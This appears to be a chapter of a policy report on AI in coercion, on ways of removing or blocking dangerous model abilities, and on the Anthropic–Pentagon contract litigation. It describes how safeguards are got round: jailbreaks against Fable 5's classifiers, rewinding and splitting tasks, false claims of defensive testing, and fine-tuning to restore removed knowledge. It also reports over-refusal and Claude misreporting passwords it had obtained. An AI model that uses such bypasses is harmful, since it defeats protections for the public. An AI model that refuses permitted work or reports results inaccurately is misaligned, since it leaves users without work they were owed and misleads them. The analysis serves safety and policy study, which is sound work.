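AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, a task that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the network's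 research section in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI expects that larger budgets or a skilled human partner would improve the models' performance.

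Real attackers have used commercial models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

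Attackers who cannot get the best closed models can soon download something close. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. A long attack run cost about $46 with the strongest, GLM-5.2, and $85 with the closed models it resembled. When another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. AISI did not claim that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's leap with the same delay, but Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available 6 to 12 months after May 2026.

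### What coercion needs besides a model

Most coercion requires things that nobody can download. To track people through a city, a government needs cameras, phone records or informants, and a register that links faces or phone numbers to names. To stop people from meeting, it needs officers and somewhere to hold those they arrest. An army needs weapons, fuel and crews. Officials also need legal authority, or enough power to act without it, because phone companies may refuse to hand over records and soldiers may refuse orders.

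Staffing is often the tightest limit. In the city of a million people, the system flagged 10,890 residents. Having two officers question each of them for half a day would take 10,890 officer-days, or about 50 officers working for a year. The model flags people faster than the police can deal with them, until the government also automates the penalties, such as by cancelling travel permits.

Dasdan argues that military competition defeats restraint, citing the war in Ukraine, where drone use rose from dozens to thousands a month within two years. That may well be true, but the armies had to obtain thousands of aircraft, along with explosives, radios and operators. Governments can limit the supply of these whether or not they limit AI models.

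Some military AI is also easy to distinguish from civilian AI. A missile's seeker must tell a tank from a lorry in a fraction of a second, using a small chip in the nose. A general-purpose language model is too large and slow for this, so engineers train a compact network on infrared or radar images of military targets. Anyone who examined the network and its training data would have little doubt about its purpose. But some specialised models have both civilian and coercive uses. The same face-recognition program can unlock a phone or identify protesters in a crowd.

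General-purpose models are more useful to armed forces for work such as reading intelligence reports and drafting plans than in the weapons themselves. The US military has used Anthropic's Claude for this kind of work. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish from civilian office work, although it can affect whom armed forces target.

The table ranks five coercive uses by how much a general-purpose model contributes on its own, from most to least. The order is a judgement based on what each use requires.

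| Coercive use | What the model contributes | What the user must add |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Finding flaws, writing exploits, choosing the next step | A route to the target, computing power, a way to profit from the access |
| Covert propaganda | Text and pictures in many languages, replies to individuals | Accounts that look genuine, an audience |
| Searching messages for dissidents | Reading, translating, linking and ranking | The messages, an identity register, officers |
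| Following people in public | Summaries and searches across records | Cameras, location data, recognition software, officers |
| Attacking with missiles or drones | Intelligence analysis and planning | Weapons, sensors, guidance software, crews |

Cyber attack comes first because both the attack and its target are software. Propaganda consists of text and images, but it has no effect if nobody sees it, and social media companies can close the accounts that spread it. A private group with a stolen model would lack most of what it needs for the remaining three.

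A government may already have the registers, records and police officers that coercive work requires, so a better model can strengthen the whole apparatus at once. The model can also replace some of the staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of some 16 million, and many of them spent their days opening letters, listening to calls and keeping files. A general-purpose model can do much of that reading and filing. Unlike a clerk, it cannot resign and has no neighbours in the files, although its developer may have trained it to refuse such work.

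## Removing or blocking dangerous abilities inside a model

Training a model to refuse leaves the unwanted ability in its weights, where a clever prompt or further training may bring it out. Developers have therefore looked for ways to prevent a model from acquiring the ability or to remove it afterwards. They also put checks around the finished model and give some customers more access than others. The main test of each method is what an attacker would need to undo it, and scientists judged denatured uranium the same way in 1946.

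### Filtering the training data

A model learns from its training text, so a developer can try to remove dangerous passages before training begins. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) scores every document for dangerous content, and the developer drops those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous text, but also more harmless text on related subjects.

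Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled examples, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless documents and compared several classifiers on them. The best classifier took too much compute to run over a whole training set, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered.

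The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8. The share of above-chance knowledge that survived was therefore

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed a third of the weapons knowledge the test could detect, or three correct answers per hundred questions, with no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. The unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that this result is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a leading model. The classifier that was best at sorting documents written by Claude also did not help in training. When the team added it as a second check, the resulting model answered slightly more of the hazardous questions correctly than the unfiltered model did, perhaps because real web pages differ from Claude's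 documents.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether someone could put the knowledge back. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on that kind of text. Safeguards that developers add after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

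By the standards of AI developers, this was still a cheap attack. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine hours. Filtering beat the older methods by a wide margin in the experiment, but that result can't show how the models would fare against a government willing to spend a thousand times as much.

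O'Brien and colleagues also found an easier way round the filter. When they put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. This weakness is likely to grow, because a model that reasons better needs less prior knowledge to understand a document. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

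It is hard to say how much companies rely on filtering training data. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are very secretive about pre-training.

Filters can also remove only the dangerous parts of a document. A long article may contain just one dangerous paragraph, and dropping the whole article wastes the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens and reports that this is cost-effective at scale and works with imperfect labels.

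### Knowledge in removable compartments

Filtering produces a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A developer that wanted to serve both a vaccine laboratory and the public would have to train two models, which is too expensive for the largest ones. Researchers have therefore tried to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model so that they can remove it later.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that sets aside some of a model's weights for an unwanted subject and lets text labelled with that subject change only those weights. Labelling always misses some text, but in these experiments the unlabelled text on the subject also mostly changed the weights set aside for it. The researchers tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared their method with two filters, one that dropped only the biology articles and one that also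 dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. For a given loss of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than either filter.

A later method, GRAM, gives each dangerous subject its own compartment. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the design, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* summarises the results of this joint work with the company AE Studio. The researchers added groups of extra neurons to every layer of the model. When the training text was about virology, the model could use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training updated only the virology group. They did the same for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each of the four groups can be switched on or off, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

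Deleting a group worked about as well as never training the model on the subject. This held for models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and general performance did not suffer. In a separate test, an attacker who fine-tuned the model on a little malicious text had about as much trouble recovering the knowledge as with a model trained on filtered data.

These are early results on small models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a weapon. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A cybersecurity compartment could hold facts about particular attacks, but it would not hold the general programming skill to which Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's exploits.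 If a developer keeps the complete model for trusted customers, someone could still steal that model and gain its dangerous abilities.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning modifies a finished model, so it takes far less computation than training a new one. One approach runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Another looks for the weights or internal signals that carry the unwanted knowledge and disrupts them.

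Unlearned knowledge tends to come back. The GRAM researchers included an unlearning method for comparison and restored the knowledge with a little fine-tuning, so the method had only suppressed it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning left the knowledge recoverable or damaged useful abilities. Unlearning may still have some value in a closed model, whose customers can't alter the weights, but it is a poor basis for publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

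### Teaching a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful and harmless requests and rewards the model for declining the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. The ability stays in the weights, so attackers look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that invents such prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from another attacker not used in training, to check that the model had not simply learned to recognise GPT-Red's tricks.

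Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports. The comparison probably flatters Astra, since the system card explains that OpenAI's attackers designed the fixed prompts to break earlier models. A determined attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds:

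1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. OpenAI therefore also runs a harder test, in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

Stricter training usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3 per cent of the most severe requests safely, and Astra answered 99.8 per cent safely. Refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent.

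OpenAI has also shown how easily a developer can reverse its own refusal training. In August 2026 it expanded Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted security workers less restricted access to its models. Daybreak Blue removes the outside checks on a general-purpose model, while Daybreak Red offers models further trained for security work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

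| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside checks made almost no difference, so the refusals had come from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber is the same model after additional training, some of which improved its skills and some of which reduced its refusals. Anyone who could train Sol's weights could presumably do something similar.

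### Classifiers around the model

A classifier that screens requests and answers works separately from the main model, so an attacker has to fool both. Anthropic relied on this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, which has identical weights, to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two differ only in their safeguards, which is why they have separate names.

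Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the cyber safeguard, in which a small program called a probe reads the model's internal signals during every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building rival frontier models. When one of them is triggered in the ordinary app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect directly get a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

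How much this protects depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is. Anthropic ran both models through several security tests, with Mythos 5 unguarded.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full working exploit for the Firefox browser's code engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average share of 16 graded steps towards an exploit in Chrome's code engine | 78% | 40% |
| Found a flaw unaided and used it to overwrite a program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
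| Reproduced a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The switch withholds most of the ability to write finished exploits but very little of the ability to reproduce flaws that someone has already described, although Opus 4.8 has some cyber safeguards of its own.

During the Chrome test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. People trying to evade them did somewhat better. Within a few hours, AISI testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it finish a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

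Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In a public contest, they made about 100,000 attempts, which the company equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that worked for a single task and none that worked generally. However, the contest used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and participants could neither automate their attempts through the API nor rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind and break a task into smaller pieces, got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, after spending five days adapting an earlier method to the final version.

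Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It hopes to notice an attack in that time and fix the weakness, much as nuclear inspectors hope to detect a diversion of nuclear material before a state has finished its bomb. It keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to recognise attacks spread over many requests. These logs serve some of the same purposes as a nuclear plant's records of its material, although an attacker can still avoid detection by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

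Blocking dangerous abilities also blocks some civilian uses. In early data, fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to a weaker model, but particular professions are heavily affected. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biological questions affected as sometimes comically broad. Anthropic admits that it set the classifiers more strictly than it would like to release the model sooner.

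### Looser limits for vetted users

Tiered access is meant to give selected users back some of the abilities that the classifiers block. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. It said it would add cyber users in consultation with the US government. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models after receiving an export control directive from the government. By September it had released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with a guarded public version and a less guarded one.

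OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. But the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on the fully hardened targets in its tests, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

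OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations first, then to paying customers. The customer version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch, for example, the model could review code for security but was blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced tasks and planned to extend that access to defenders later through Daybreak Blue.

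OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it considers risky. The model then declines most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would accept from an ordinary customer. The same weights therefore behave in at least three ways, depending on what OpenAI believes about the person asking.

To join Daybreak, an applicant must prove their identity, secure their account, accept monitoring and promise in a legal statement to do only authorised work. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. These conditions respond to a complaint from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had been running into high refusal rates.

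Vetting fails if an unapproved person gains access to a trusted user's account, or if the user goes beyond the approved work. OpenAI lists both among the threats it plans for. Anyone who stole the weights would bypass the tiers altogether. Anthropic judges that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. The company doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority.

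Access tiers also separate users by how much the developer trusts them, not by whether their uses are civilian or coercive. A spy agency can pass an identity check. Anthropic makes separate Claude Gov models for American national security customers, so the tier with looser limits may be the one used for coercion.

### Which abilities can come out

The best abilities to remove are those that depend on facts few people need. Recipes for known biological weapons are the clearest example. A model can do office work just as well without training on how to grow and spread a particular pathogen, and the filtering experiments suggest that a developer can remove such knowledge with little effect on the model's performance in other subjects.

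Dangerous abilities are harder to remove when they draw on general biology. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the models for this, yet they beat specialised protein models by reasoning from general biology. OpenAI asked scientists for laboratory procedures they had used themselves, had them alter any that came from publications, and introduced errors for a model to find. Astra answered 48.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 36.4 per cent for an expert at the 80th percentile. A filter that removed every published weapons protocol would probably leave much of this ability intact, and removing the ability itself would mean removing much of the biology that doctors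 and researchers want.

That loss could be large. Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Six pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but if the model can replace a specialist, people with harmful aims can get the same help from it.

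Hacking skill is harder still to remove, because so much of it is programming skill. But OpenAI's experience with Daybreak shows that a developer can block some uses even when it can't separate the abilities behind them. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 2 per cent of the advanced requests in the other test, so a customer could get a lot of help with defence and very little with a finished attack. This depends on the model recognising what the customer is asking for, and somebody who has found a flaw with its help can write the exploit elsewhere.

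When the task is analyzing people, even the request reveals little about whether the purpose is civilian or coercive. A telephone company ranking complaints and a security service ranking dissidents need the same reading, matching and sorting. Persuasion is similar, since explaining a vaccine to a frightened parent requires knowledge of what frightens people and which words calm them. To keep a model from learning this, a developer would have to filter most advertising, politics and fiction from its training data. None of the new classifiers on Fable 5 covers surveillance or persuasion.

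### The comparison with denaturing

A filtered model, like denatured uranium, remains limited even if someone steals or copies it. A classifier on a company's server is more like the fence and guards around a nuclear plant.

Denaturing works for uranium because reactors don't need the high enrichment it removes, and because few people own the enrichment plant needed to restore it. Removing a model's knowledge of particular pathogens meets the first condition, since most customers never miss it, but not the second. An attacker who can find the relevant text can restore the knowledge by pasting the text into a prompt or fine-tuning the model on it for a few hours. The remaining protection comes from the scarcity of that text and from the laboratory skill that any biological weapon still requires.

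Coding, persuasion and the analysis of people also fail the first condition. They resemble plutonium in this respect, because denaturing plutonium makes it a worse fuel without making it safe. Similarly, a coding model that could no longer find flaws in code would be a worse product, and it might regain the ability the next time its general programming skill improved.

Developers can manage these abilities only by controlling access, and this works only while the strongest models stay closed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by training it further. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in cyber attack. If a bank needed a year to repair its software, attackers would have a model as capable as today's closed ones, without the safeguards, before the repairs were finished, unless the developers of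 open models held theirs back.

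## Drawing the line by contract and law

Once a developer has accepted an army as a customer, vetting users no longer separates civilian from coercive uses. The developer can still forbid certain uses in its contract, and legislators can forbid them for everyone. The main test of contractual limits has been a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which now calls itself the Department of War.

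### What Anthropic's terms covered

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through platforms run by other companies. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had little control after that. A monitor in Claude Gov scores requests for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic never sees the scores. The company also can't read the requests, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has installed. Anthropic's training still influences how the model behaves, but otherwise the company relied on the customer's promise to follow a usage policy.

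The policy allowed a good deal of coercive work, including offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and rank targets. Anthropic's terms did not forbid this as long as people decided what to attack. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans also made the final decisions when it used AI tools in the war with Iran. But an officer who has to approve a long list of targets in a short time may do little more than accept the software's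 ranking. That would still count as a human decision under the contract, so the ban on autonomous weapons covered less of the targeting process than it seemed to.

The restrictions caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

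In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

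Anthropic had different reasons for its two refusals. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove. It objected to mass surveillance partly because, as its chief executive Dario Amodei argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts who had to read such records themselves could follow only a few people, but a model could go through everyone's. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow that if each purchase and search was legal.

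The clause also leaves room for autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can change the policy.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, having already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

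On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Little more than an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he signed two formal designations under different laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains how this split the litigation. Anthropic challenged the wider orders before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, along with the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a Pentagon procurement law. It had to challenge the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

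The only detailed justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March, a day after the designations, he told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, so a company that openly insisted on a contract term did not fit the definition, however stubborn it was.

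By August the government had also stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. But Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to replace the model with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test and approve before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

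Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had risen partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", though the restrictions themselves had caused no alarm in the two years they had been in place. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the department used Michael's instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

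The ruling gives a developer some protection against punishment for its terms, but does not require the government to accept them. Lin repeatedly said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic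 PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, defines risk more broadly. It covers the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because it builds in restrictions that stop Claude from doing certain tasks. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", also implied a bad motive. The majority disagreed. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that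 the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive required? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
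| Due process | Violated | Satisfied by prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Outcome | Designation and wider orders set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The majority's distinction between a contract position and public advocacy is hard to apply here because Anthropic was defending the same two restrictions in the negotiations and in the press.

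The factual basis for the ruling was also thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a federal agency, and Anthropic had reportedly claimed that its terms ruled out an operation the military might carry out. But the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. On the military operation, Lin found instead that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

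Henderson thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send employees into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk.

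The ruling could discourage developers from training restrictions into their models. Katsas stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A trained limit is more durable than a contract term because it stays with the model wherever it is used and doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. But it is also easier to describe as manipulation, so a developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to rely on contract terms instead.

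The designation covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In late November the request was still pending.

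### Reliability and democratic authority

The Pentagon may have been right to reject Anthropic's terms, even though the designations have legal weaknesses. An officer who depends on a system needs to know beforehand what it will do. A model trained to refuse some requests has to interpret each one, and it may mistake a permitted operation for a forbidden one. Tests before deployment can't cover every situation in a war. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic itself says that Claude is too unpredictable to control weapons, so the company can hardly be sure that it will refuse only when it should.

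Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If his account is right, the arrangement would have been unworkable for a commander under fire. It would also have given a private company a say in particular operations, not just in general terms agreed in advance.

Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in May that the Pentagon could avoid all these problems by buying a different model, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. This is a good answer for software that the Pentagon buys directly, but a contractor might build Claude into a larger system that the Pentagon then depends on. The government therefore has some reason to want the power to exclude a model from its entire supply chain. Lin replied that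 ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern.

The Pentagon also argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president or members of Congress who misuse the armed forces but have no such power over the managers of an AI company. Even someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions might object if another company's owner forbade the use of its model to defend an ally he disliked. If only a few companies have the strongest models, their terms could become military policy that nobody voted for. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national security claims and that a company may decline government business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

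Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but the dispute was over whether a supplier may set limits in advance. On that question the democratic argument is weaker. A government can turn down terms it dislikes, and winning an election doesn't normally entitle it to buy everything it wants from a company. The argument also depends on the law setting adequate limits and on someone enforcing them. In surveillance, the executive often interprets the law in secret, and the people it watches may never learn enough to go to court. The best remedy would be for Congress to decide by statute what surveillance and weapons it will allow, since that would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Until then, an "all lawful uses" term leaves many of the decisions to the department that wants to use the model.

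### The terms other developers accepted

Anthropic's refusal affected the Pentagon less because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had received agreements with the same maximum value as Anthropic's in 2025. In February 2026 xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

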